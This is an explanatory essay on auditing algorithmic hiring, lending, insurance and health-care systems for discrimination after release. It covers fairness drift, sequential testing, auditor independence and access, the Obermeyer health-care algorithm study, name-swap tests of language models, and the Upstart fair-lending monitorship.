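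The FTC's ban on deceptive practices can also be used against state laws on AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to explain when the ban overrides state laws that require AI developers to alter truthful outputs. The order cited Colorado's law as an example of what the administration opposed.

State law offers more ways to sue. Every state has a statute like the FTC Act, and nearly all of them let both consumers and the attorney general sue. But after years of industry lobbying, seven states exempt most lenders and creditors, and 21 exempt insurance companies. Two states even make consumers who lose pay the company's legal fees.

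## Why keep auditing after release, and why from outside

The main argument for auditing a system after its release is that disparities can grow. A lender can search for a fairer model, document everything, launch with a small disparity and have a large one a year later. Whether people outside the company should do the auditing is a separate question. Advocates tend to argue for both at once, but either can be right without the other. A company could monitor its own model for years, or an outside auditor could examine it only once, before launch.

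### How a launch test goes out of date

The argument for continued testing has four steps:

1. A test before release measures a model's results for one set of people, at one cut-off, with one version of the model.
2. After release, the people, the cut-off and the model can all change.
3. These changes can turn a small disparity into a large one.
4. The developer cannot reliably predict which way the disparity will move, so someone has to measure it again.

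Changing the cut-off is the simplest example. Suppose a lender buys a credit score and, at launch, uses it to approve 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. A year later, the lender raises the cut-off to reduce defaults, without changing the model.

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap | Adverse impact ratio | Black rejection rate ÷ white rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
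| At launch | 50% | 42% | 8 points | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| After the stricter cut-off | 30% | 22% | 8 points | 0.73 | 1.11 |

The ratio fell below four-fifths because an eight-point gap is a larger share of 30 than of 50, but the other two measures in the table hardly moved. The lender now has a ratio that calls for scrutiny, while the developer's launch report still shows 0.84. A careful developer could have dealt with this problem by reporting the ratio at several cut-offs, but that would not deal with a change in who applies.

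Changes in who applies can create a disparity after launch. The earlier hiring model had equal error rates and selected 56% of white and 44% of Black applicants, because 60% and 40% of them would have done the job well. If the share of Black applicants who would have done the job well had also been 60% at launch, and had fallen to 40% when the employer began recruiting in new places, the ratio of selection rates would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.79 with no change in the error rates. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves more generally that if only the share of qualified people in each group changes, error rates hold steady while some other fairness measures can drift. The employer might have a good justification for the change, but a tester who watched only error rates would miss it.

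Cook County, which includes Chicago, reassesses a third of its territory for property tax each year, so a home's official value normally stays fixed for three years while prices move. The county had long over-assessed cheap homes, so their owners paid too much tax. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, found that between 2017 and 2022 prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods in the southern suburbs and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. These price changes reduced the bias against cheap homes by nearly a fifth before the county had changed any values.

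The county then introduced a new machine-learning model, one area at a time. In Chicago, in 2021, it removed about half the bias. In the southern suburbs, in 2023, it had no detectable effect, partly because price changes had already reduced the bias. Prices there also stalled that year in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the new values in those places were too high. In Chicago, prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising, and the same model left their homes under-assessed. An auditor who saw only one of these areas would have credited or blamed the model for the effects of the housing market. A hiring score should drift less directly, since the software calculates a new one for each applicant. Insurance premiums and loan prices are more like tax assessments because they stay fixed for a term.

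Updating a model can also change the gap between groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict which patients would die, return to hospital or catch pneumonia within 30 days, then checked them every quarter through 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged and recalibrated another whenever its predictions for patients as a whole got worse. In the unchanged copies, the accuracy gap between men and women widened for all three outcomes. Recalibration brought the gap back to about its original size for readmissions, only partly for deaths, and not at all for pneumonia.

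Recalibration could also preserve a gap. Without updates, the pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men, which narrowed the gap between men and women. Recalibrating the model helped men more than women and preserved the original gap. Men had 91% of the operations, so they dominated any update aimed at the average patient. But drift is not inevitable. The readmission model's gaps between Black and white patients stayed roughly stable for the decade.

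Some employers use a language model to read résumés, and the model's maker can replace it with a new version. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants who differed only in having a distinctively white or Black name. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) advanced applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured those with Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no significant gap. An employer that tested GPT-3.5-turbo and then moved to GPT-4o-mini would have had a report that was wrong about the direction of the bias.

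These gaps are small, and the experiment compares models that customers knowingly choose, so it is only indirect evidence about updates they don't notice. It also measures how a person's name changes a model's output, which is closer to disparate treatment than to disparate impact. The best evidence from hiring software in use is still the pymetrics study, in which Bommasani and colleagues found large gaps at some positions even though the company tries to remove bias before release.

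### What to record and how often to test

A monitor who sees only that the ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.73 cannot tell why. To find out, the company has to record, for every decision:

- the date, the job or product, and the version of the model
- the score, the cut-off in force and the final decision, including any human override
- the applicant's race, sex and age, stated or estimated
- later on, how the people it accepted turned out

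With these records the monitor can separate the causes. It can first apply the old cut-off to the new scores. If the original 50% and 42% come back, the new cut-off is responsible. If they don't, the monitor can run the old version of the model on the new applicants. If the gap then shrinks, the update caused at least some of it, and otherwise the applicants have probably changed. This second test works only if the company has kept the old version, as Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* recommends. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want public bodies to require access to change logs and incident reports in their contracts with vendors.

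Selection rates can be measured immediately, but outcomes may take years. A lender with three-year loans, for example, must wait to see who repays. In some places the monitor will have neither complete outcomes nor group data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that data protection law may stop a company from collecting data on sensitive characteristics, which makes monitoring much harder.

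Existing rules mostly time audits by the calendar or by changes to the software. Liu lists New York City's yearly audits, the EU's new assessment after a substantial modification, and a 2022 settlement under which Meta reported to an independent reviewer every four months. SafeRent's settlement requires an outside party to validate any new tenant score before use. None of these would have detected the change in the southern suburbs when it happened. Liu would have auditors follow the market instead and test when its cheap and expensive segments start to diverge. A lender could similarly test after any change in its cut-off, model or advertising, as well as at regular intervals.

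How long to wait between regular tests depends on how many people apply. At approval rates of 50% and 42%, the gap reaches a z of 1.96 with about 300 applicants from each group. A lender with 100 Black applicants a month would learn little from monthly tests and should wait at least a quarter. Smaller groups require a far longer wait. Even with more than a million operations, Davis and colleagues had too few patients who were neither Black nor white to compare them quarter by quarter. Asian and Pacific Islander patients had about 500 operations a quarter, so at the overall death rate of 1%, about five would have been fatal.

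### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

Testing one model repeatedly produces false alarms for the same reason that testing many positions at once does. If a model treats two groups exactly alike and the company tests each quarter's applicants at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, after one year and about 64% after five. Adding each new batch to the old data and retesting the total raises that chance more slowly, but a monitor who keeps testing long enough will eventually get a false alarm.

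A simple way to reduce false alarms is to use a stricter threshold, as Davis and colleagues did in choosing 1% instead of 5%. However, real problems then take longer to detect. Another option is to treat an alarm as a reason to look again and act only if the next quarter's applicants also produce one. In the example, that would cut the chance of acting on a false alarm over five years from 64% to under 5%.

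Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, designed a test that allows an auditor to look as often as she likes. Imagine that she starts with $1 and compares applicants in pairs, one white and one Black. Before each pair she bets a fifth of her money that the lender will approve only the white applicant:

new money = old money × [1 + 0.2 × (w − b)]

Here w is 1 if the lender approves the white applicant and 0 if not, and b is defined the same way for the Black applicant. Her money grows by 20% if the lender approves only the white applicant, shrinks by 20% if it approves only the Black one, and otherwise stays the same. If the approval rates are equal, she breaks even on average, and the chance that her money reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. If she raises the alarm only at $20, her overall false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%.

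With approval rates of 50% and 42%, the auditor would typically need about 500 pairs, compared with 300 applicants from each group for a single ordinary test. She needs more applicants because this test lets her stop at any moment. In the full method, the size and direction of the bet adjust to the results so far, and the test remains valid if the model changes partway through.

Testing for exact equality would be too strict for most purposes, because the score with a ratio of 0.84 would eventually trigger the alarm too. Chugg and colleagues offer a test that allows a gap up to a chosen size. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also allows a gap, and its auditor queries the model one case at a time until the answer is clear.

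Any monitor that tolerates small gaps will miss some problems. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up how far a fairness gap exceeds a limit of 0.1 and raises an alarm when the total is large enough. In a simulated change, it did not flag five models until seven or eight steps after the change began. It never flagged a sixth, whose gap rose from 0.010 to about 0.13, because the excess was too small and too brief.

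### Why the company shouldn't be the only tester

A company could do all the testing described so far itself, and it is well placed to because it has the data. But it has an interest in a favourable result, and it can keep the findings to itself. Its testers also tend to test for what worries the company, which may not be what worries the people its algorithm judges. Outsiders without ties to the company avoid these problems, so they should test as well.

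Some evidence suggests that companies overrule their own critics. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites reports that Google dismissed researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and that Facebook suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias. Interviews by Black and colleagues showed that executives at lenders can launch a model over the objections of the fair lending staff.

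Narrow questions may matter more, because honest testers ask them too. A company that sells crime-prediction software will naturally ask whether it serves its customers, the police, before asking how it affects the people they stop. Even internal auditors with some independence may share the blind spots of the teams they review, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns about government agencies.

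When companies keep their insiders' findings secret, nobody else can learn from them. The public learned about the bias in Amazon's recruiting model from a Reuters reporter, a few years after the company found it. Secrecy also makes it hard to compare how well insiders and outsiders detect bias. The famous discoveries come from outsiders partly because companies rarely announce the problems that their own staff catch and fix.

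Hiring an outsider does not guarantee independence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers found that 59% did. The reports became more accurate when the researchers had a central fund pay the auditors instead. Auditing an algorithm involves more judgement than measuring smoke, so a client's influence would probably be harder to detect.

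Two audits of hiring software show how much the arrangement between company and auditor matters. The video interview company HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, which read the documentation for one assessment and discussed improvements with staff but did not analyse the company's data or models. HireVue misrepresented the audit in a press release and made people sign a confidentiality agreement to read it. Pymetrics gave researchers at Northeastern University its data and source code and paid them through a grant before they had results. Brookings considers that audit much more thorough, but Raji and colleagues object that the company still helped to frame the questions. Both judgements seem right, since the auditors examined the models closely but did not publish bias statistics for the finished models, and a rejected applicant would want those statistics.

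The usual safeguards for auditors' independence come from financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with the most advanced AI developers, would make payment independent of the result, publish auditors' conflicts of interest, and require a cooling-off period before someone moves between an auditor and its client. Raji and colleagues would go further and have a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor. They are less sure about making companies change auditors regularly. In one study of nearly 17,000 factory audits, inspectors were more lenient with sites they had visited before, but a new auditor needs time to learn how the company works.

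### The health-care algorithm

The best-known outside audit concerns the medical algorithm that used spending as a measure of need. Hospitals used it to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, from Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict their medical costs for the following year.

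In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues used data from a large academic hospital that ran the software. They could match the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results from 2013 to 2015. Patients had stated their own race, so the researchers did not have to estimate it. The hospital automatically picked patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

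Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm's predictions were accurate for both groups. But at the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, probably because they had more trouble getting care or less reason to trust it. A model that predicts costs accurately therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

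The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation. The researchers took the white patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the two were equally ill. The Black share of the patients picked automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a working model would have to predict. When the researchers trained new models on three different targets, the results were less dramatic but still far apart:

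| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in that top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

An auditor who calculated only selection rates would have cleared the original algorithm. Black patients made up 11.9% of the hospital's records and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so the algorithm picked them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. Under the four-fifths rule, white patients would have seemed disadvantaged. But Black patients were so much sicker that even this higher rate was too low.

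Human review made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled. Black patients were 19.2% of those who eventually enrolled. If the hospital had chosen at random among people with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

The researchers took no money from the company, signed no confidentiality agreement, and had no contact with it until they had finished. When they got in touch, the company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Changing the target to a mix of predicted health and predicted cost cut the bias by 84%. The company could have run this check all along. According to the Star Tribune, it publicly defended the model as "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

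### Arguments against outside audits

External audits usually happen after an algorithm has already done harm. Hospitals were using the health-care algorithm on millions of patients before anyone published anything about it, and correcting it did not help the patients they had already passed over. This delay is a good reason to test before release as well, but later audits are still needed because some evidence, such as the real scores and subsequent illnesses used in the 2019 study, is available only after release. Regulators could shorten the delay by collecting complaints, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, and sending auditors where complaints are most frequent. Complaints about nursing homes predict how badly the homes perform at later inspections. But patients cannot tell when an algorithm has ranked them too low, and Raji and colleagues note that people in poor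 and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with city streets. A complaint system would therefore help most if auditors also picked some targets at random.

Companies also worry that an audit will expose trade secrets or personal data. Other industries have long dealt with this problem, and every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed, from nursing homes to company accounts, lets auditors see confidential information. Brookings notes that auditors need access to code and data but the public does not. For the health-care study, Obermeyer and colleagues published their code with an artificial data set that imitates the patients' records. Readers can use it to check the method but cannot confirm that the real data produced the reported numbers, so they still have to trust the auditors to some extent.

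The objection about legal risk is harder to answer. On 25 October 2019, the date of the journal issue that carried the study, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the letter as calling the results "unlawful in New York", whether intentional or not. Such letters give company lawyers another reason to discourage testing.

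A disparity creates legal risk whether or not a company audits for it, but a company that never looks may never have to answer for it. If audits are voluntary, companies that volunteer take on a risk that less careful competitors avoid. Compulsory audits would remove that disadvantage. Lawmakers could also reduce penalties for companies that fix problems quickly. The reduction should depend on the repair, whereas the presumption in Colorado's 2024 law depends on completing paperwork.

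The most basic objection is that an auditor may approve a system whose goal is unfair. Ragnedda and Ruiu call it "bias laundering" when an institution makes a political choice about what to predict, an auditor checks the technical result, and the institution presents that choice to the public with the auditor's approval. They want auditors to ask who set the objective and what alternatives they considered, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest its decisions. The health-care algorithm is a good example of the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that it would have passed a conventional check of whether cost was a valid measure.

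Auditors do not have to accept the target an algorithm was built to predict. The researchers in 2019 rejected cost as the target, and they were free to do so because nobody had hired them to answer a narrower question. A rule on audits could give hired auditors some of the same freedom by requiring them to report results for at least one other defensible target, as the comparison of three models does. A hospital that saw those results would have to explain why it preferred to predict cost.

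Continued outside audits would not settle whether a hospital should ration nurses by score, or whether an employer may turn people away because they are likely to quit. Auditors have no special authority on such questions, which belong to legislatures, managers and the people affected. But auditors can state the system's goal at the top of the report and say whether they examined that goal or took it as given.

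## How outside auditors work and what access they need

An outside auditor's conclusions depend mostly on the access they have. A journalist may have only the application form that everyone fills in, while an auditor under contract may have the applicants' records and the model. The table lists five kinds of access, from least to most.

| Access | What the auditor supplies | What the auditor obtains | What the auditor can conclude |
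|---|---|---|---|
| Matched applications | Invented applicants who differ in one trait | The decision on each | Whether that trait changes the decision |
| Queries to the system | Any inputs the auditor likes | A score or decision for each | How the output responds to each input |
| Scraped or public records | Collecting software or a records request | Results that the public can see | Whether visible results differ by group, but seldom why |
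| The company's decision data | Statistical tests and often estimated race | Real applicants, scores and outcomes | How large the disparity really is |
| The model and its documents | Expertise and computing | Inputs, target, code and test reports | What causes the disparity and whether a fairer model exists |

### Matched applications

The auditor submits pairs of applications that are identical except for one trait and compares the decisions. The applicant who exposed iTutorGroup did this by changing the birth date. Economists have long done it by changing the names on invented résumés.

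Gao and colleagues used the economists' design in an audit that found the direction of racial bias changed between generations of language models. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair were matched on education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether their name sounded white or Black. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to giving the applicant a phone interview. They also set the models to always give their most likely answer, so that random variation would not affect the comparison.

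GPT-3.5-turbo treated both applicants alike in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs, and those pairs provide no evidence about bias. In the other 1,396, it advanced only the white applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times. If names made no difference, each group's applicant would be the only one advanced about 698 times, and that count would rarely differ by more than 40 by chance.

The overall gap can hide how often a name changes the decision. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, favoured Black applicants by 3.01 percentage points, but it advanced only one of the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. That works out to about 2,180 pairs in which only the Black applicant advanced and about 1,460 in which only the white applicant did. Most of these differences cancel out in the average, but each one still disadvantages an applicant.

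It is easy to design a matched test that accidentally varies more than the trait being tested. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, 2,484 résumés in twelve versions each, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Every model's average salary estimate was higher for the men, by 1% to 2.8%. But the versions also differed in wording, with terms such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers then used the same wording for both sexes on 300 résumés. The name, title and pronouns alone still raised men's estimates in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

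The result also depends on what the auditor asks. Ten of the 13 models that Gao and colleagues tested for sex bias advanced women more often than men, by up to 5.8 points, but a model that does this could still suggest lower salaries for women. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding realistic context to the prompt produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication in which Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their analysis in advance and changed only the names on hiring, lending and medical applications. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants mattered about as much as who the applicants were.

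All these researchers wrote their own prompts, so their results are weak evidence about a particular employer, whose software adds its own instructions and whose staff may overrule its output. An auditor can test the whole process by applying through the employer's own form, but each test needs a real vacancy and may take weeks.

The more basic limit is that a matched test can miss disparate impact completely. The commuting algorithm would pass one even though its adverse impact ratio is 0.6.

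### Queries to a live system

An auditor who can query a system freely can do better. This is often called black-box access because the auditor sees the system's inputs and outputs but not how it works. With the commuting algorithm, the auditor could submit thousands of invented applicants at different distances and learn that it recommends 14% of those nearby and 4% of those far away. If census records showed that 60% of white residents and 20% of Black residents live nearby, the auditor could estimate selection rates of 10% and 6%. These are the true figures in that example, and the estimate requires no data from the employer. It would be wrong if applicants didn't resemble the area's residents.

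Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. Queries don't expose the company's code or training data. Auditors can run them before release and repeat the same test after the company changes its model. Queries also produce evidence about the system itself, whereas a gap between groups in past decisions may partly reflect who applied. But they can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

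Cen and Alur also compare an audit to a statistical test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose an algorithm selects 30 of 50 white applicants and 21 of 50 Black applicants. The ratio of selection rates is 0.70, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. The company passes if the rule presumes compliance, but must produce more data if the rule presumes a disparity until the company shows otherwise. A legislature that requires audits should specify which presumption applies, because that choice determines who is harmed when the evidence is weak.

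Auditors should also query the version of the system that customers use, preferably without warning. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. A company could also prepare a model for an audit it knows is coming.

### Scraped and public records

Outsiders can collect the results of some systems. Researchers repeatedly audited which users see which adverts on Facebook and found that the company was still discriminating against minority users in job and housing adverts after saying it would stop. Liu could study property tax in Cook County because the assessments and sale prices were available. The National Fair Housing Alliance used public mortgage records, which don't include repayment data.

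Companies and governments publish results for their own reasons and typically leave out much of what an auditor needs. An auditor who scrapes data and finds that fewer women see a job advert can't easily tell whether the advertiser, the software or the price of reaching women caused the difference. Hiring and lending decisions leave almost no public record, and applicants often don't know that an algorithm evaluated them.

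Companies can also cut off auditors' access. According to Raji and colleagues, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its adverts, and AlgorithmWatch, a German group, faced legal threats over its study of Instagram. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, subpoenaed groups that had scrutinised it.

### The company's decision data

Only records of real decisions show how an algorithm affected the people who applied. Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues such records under a written agreement. Obermeyer and colleagues got theirs from a hospital that used the health-care algorithm, so they didn't need the developer's permission. Getting records from an algorithm's users deserves to be more common, since employers, landlords and hospitals often hold data that a vendor would rather keep private.

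A company that supplies the data for its own audit can choose what to leave out. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers that missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and the interviews beforehand. When Facebook gave data to social scientists, the files came late and incomplete, without clear definitions of the columns. An auditor should therefore ask how many applications the company received in total and check that the files add up to that number.

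### The model and its documents

*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of what access to a company's systems adds. An auditor submits test applications to an insurer and finds that people in some neighbourhoods pay more. The test applications can't show why, but with access to the insurer's systems, the auditor traces the difference to old accident data from a time when those neighbourhoods had more young drivers. The insurer can then replace the data.

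Auditors learn much less from documents when they can't also examine the model, as ORCAA's review of one HireVue assessment showed. An auditor who reads that a company tested for bias can't confirm it from the document alone.

Cen and Alur think that auditors often don't need full access to a company's development process, partly because they can't tailor their methods to every system. Their argument is reasonable for measuring a disparity but less convincing for the third step of the disparate impact test, where an auditor looking for a fairer model has to train alternatives on past cases with known outcomes and compare them with the original. A company can allow this without handing over its code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition systems by having vendors run their models through a special interface, so it gets the results without seeing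 the models.

### Commissioned and uncommissioned audits

Writers on auditing define "external" differently. Cen and Alur call an auditor external if the company hired it, while Raji and colleagues reserve the word for people with no contract or job with the company. The underlying distinction is between commissioned and uncommissioned auditors.

| | Commissioned | Uncommissioned |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak unless someone else picks or pays the auditor | Strong, though the auditor may be an opponent or want publicity |
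| Access | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes including the model | Usually matched applications, queries or public records |
| Freedom to publish | Limited by the contract | Wide, subject to legal threats |

Auditors hired by a company tend to learn much more than uninvited auditors but publish much less. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit differs little from the company checking itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides the scope and has no duty to act on the result.

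Commissioned and uninvited audits depend on each other. Companies often commission an audit because an uninvited critic has embarrassed them, and the hired auditor can then check whether the critic was right. This happened at Upstart, an online lender, in the most fully documented commissioned audit of a lending model.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's lending model used borrowers' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, and Democratic senators wrote to ask about it.

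Before any outside testing, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group, so that these colleges matched the others on average. Nobody outside the company has measured the effect of these changes, because the monitor tested only the later version.

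#### The terms

In December 2020 Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The contract, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), tried to solve the usual problems of a commissioned audit:

- Upstart paid, up to $1.75 million in total, but the fee could not depend on the findings.
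- Upstart had to provide the data the tests needed. It could withhold source code and similar secrets unless the monitor decided that the work required them.
- All sides could comment on each draft for two weeks, and the monitor had the final say if they disagreed.
- Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time.
- The two groups promised not to sue Upstart over lending discrimination during the term, unless it refused a recommendation or broke the agreement and failed to put this right within 30 days.

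Upstart paid for the audit, but the groups that had criticized it helped choose who did it and could read the confidential reports, which made it hard for Upstart to choose a lenient auditor. The weak point was that the auditor could never publish Upstart's score on any test. The public knows that the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, but not whether it was 0.89 or 0.60. Nobody could go to court to enforce Upstart's promise to adopt the auditor's recommendations. If Upstart refused, the groups could end the agreement and recover their right to sue.

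#### The findings

The monitor, working with the consultancies Sentrana and BLDS, tested applications from the first quarter of 2021. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) explains that the monitor considered a gap large enough to pursue only if it was statistically significant and the ratio was below 0.90. For interest rates, the monitor used a standardised mean difference above 0.30.

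It chose a threshold of 0.90 instead of the usual four-fifths (0.80) because developers can change a fully automated model and measure the result, while a hiring test is harder to adjust. Without a threshold, every small loss would count, and a lender would have to reject an alternative model that raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 because it lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

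Of the groups the monitor tested, only Black applicants had a significantly lower approval rate with a ratio below 0.90. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but these gaps were below the threshold.

The monitor's methods make the result on prices less reassuring. The monitor used race estimates that Upstart supplied and split each applicant between groups according to BISG probabilities, a method that tends to shrink gaps. It also used the limits of the most permissive of Upstart's large lending partners, so some applicants counted as approved might not have met a stricter lender's limits. The finding about approvals is more credible because the gap appeared despite these choices.

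The monitor found no sign that any single input acted as a proxy for race, national origin or sex, but it could not test the combinations of inputs that the model forms.

#### The dispute over alternatives

By its third report, in September 2022, the monitor, Relman Colfax, had found a model that would probably have been a workable, less discriminatory alternative to Upstart's. Upstart had meanwhile updated its own model, so Relman Colfax recommended a method for future searches instead of the model it had found. Upstart accepted most of the method but rejected the rule for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough.

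Suppose the current model has a measured accuracy of 0.740, give or take 0.006, and a fairer alternative has 0.735. (These numbers are invented, and Upstart's real measure concerned predicted cash flows.) Under the monitor's rule, the alternative is accurate enough because 0.735 lies within the current model's likely range, 0.734 to 0.746. Upstart compared the two models directly. Both models are tested on the same loans, so the estimate of the difference is more precise, perhaps 0.005, give or take 0.002. On that test the alternative is measurably worse, and Upstart could keep its model.

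Upstart had the better statistical argument about whether the alternative is less accurate. The monitor replied that a difference can be real and still too small to matter, and that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model. Both points are right, but the monitor's range mostly reflects how many loans the test used, not what matters to a business. With four times as many loans, the range would shrink to about 0.737 to 0.743, and the monitor would have to reject the same alternative. A lender can avoid this problem by fixing a limit in advance, based on the loss it would tolerate elsewhere, and the monitor noted that some lenders do this.

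Relman Colfax, the monitor, conceded in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that a court might side with Upstart. It also reported that the alternative model performed almost the same as the original at predicting default alone. The two models differed in how well they predicted default and early repayment together, which affects the returns of the lenders and investors who fund Upstart's loans.

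Upstart now tests every model update, searches for alternatives whenever a ratio falls below 0.90, and has improved its check for age proxies. It also said it had built a search method based on adversarial training, which it planned to use for disparate impact only when a ratio falls below 0.80. The monitor did not check how well the method works. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), an Upstart executive said the company's own measures achieve the same fairness objectives, a claim outsiders have no way to check.

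This well-designed commissioned audit produced the most detailed public account of how to test a working credit model, and it changed the company's procedures. There is no public evidence that it raised the approval rate for Black applicants. The agreement called for a report every four months, but the monitor issued only four in three years. The monitor said elaborate confidentiality safeguards made the tests much more laborious than the same work inside a company or a regulator.

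### What changed after public audits

The best-known uncommissioned audit that changed products is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Using only queries, they showed that the products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the test, all three companies had released new versions that made fewer mistakes, with the largest improvement for darker-skinned women. Products from two companies that the first audit had left out did much worse on that group than the updated ones.

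That comparison suggests naming a company helps, but that the effect doesn't automatically spread to its competitors. Three companies are too few to prove this, and they might have been improving anyway.

NIST, the US standards agency, had tested face recognition for years before it followed outside auditors in comparing results across demographic groups. In 2019, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Several large companies later suspended sales of face recognition to police, though political pressure in 2020 probably mattered at least as much as the audits.

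The same episode shows how a company can use an audit's credibility to promote itself. Clearview AI announced that it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method that the American Civil Liberties Union had used to criticise a competitor. Even if true, this claim did not address the main complaint against Clearview, that it had collected people's photographs without permission.

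### Proposed safeguards

Raji and colleagues, Farley and Lansang, and practising auditors broadly agree on what the field lacks, although they would build it differently.

Raji and colleagues want auditors to be accredited. Training seems to improve inspections. According to their paper, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and in a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. The evidence that government licences improve quality is much weaker, and licences also reduce the number of people who can do the work. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional body, open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics.

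Accredited auditors would need a fixed set of criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by staff of the audit firm BABL AI, proposes a "criterion audit", in which the auditor checks a system against a public list of requirements drawn from a law or standard. The company submits evidence for each requirement. The auditor verifies it, for example by watching the company repeat a calculation, then publishes whether the system met each requirement and whether it passed overall. For hiring tools, the firm's list covers selection rates, who in the company is responsible for managing bias, and whether the company assessed the risks.

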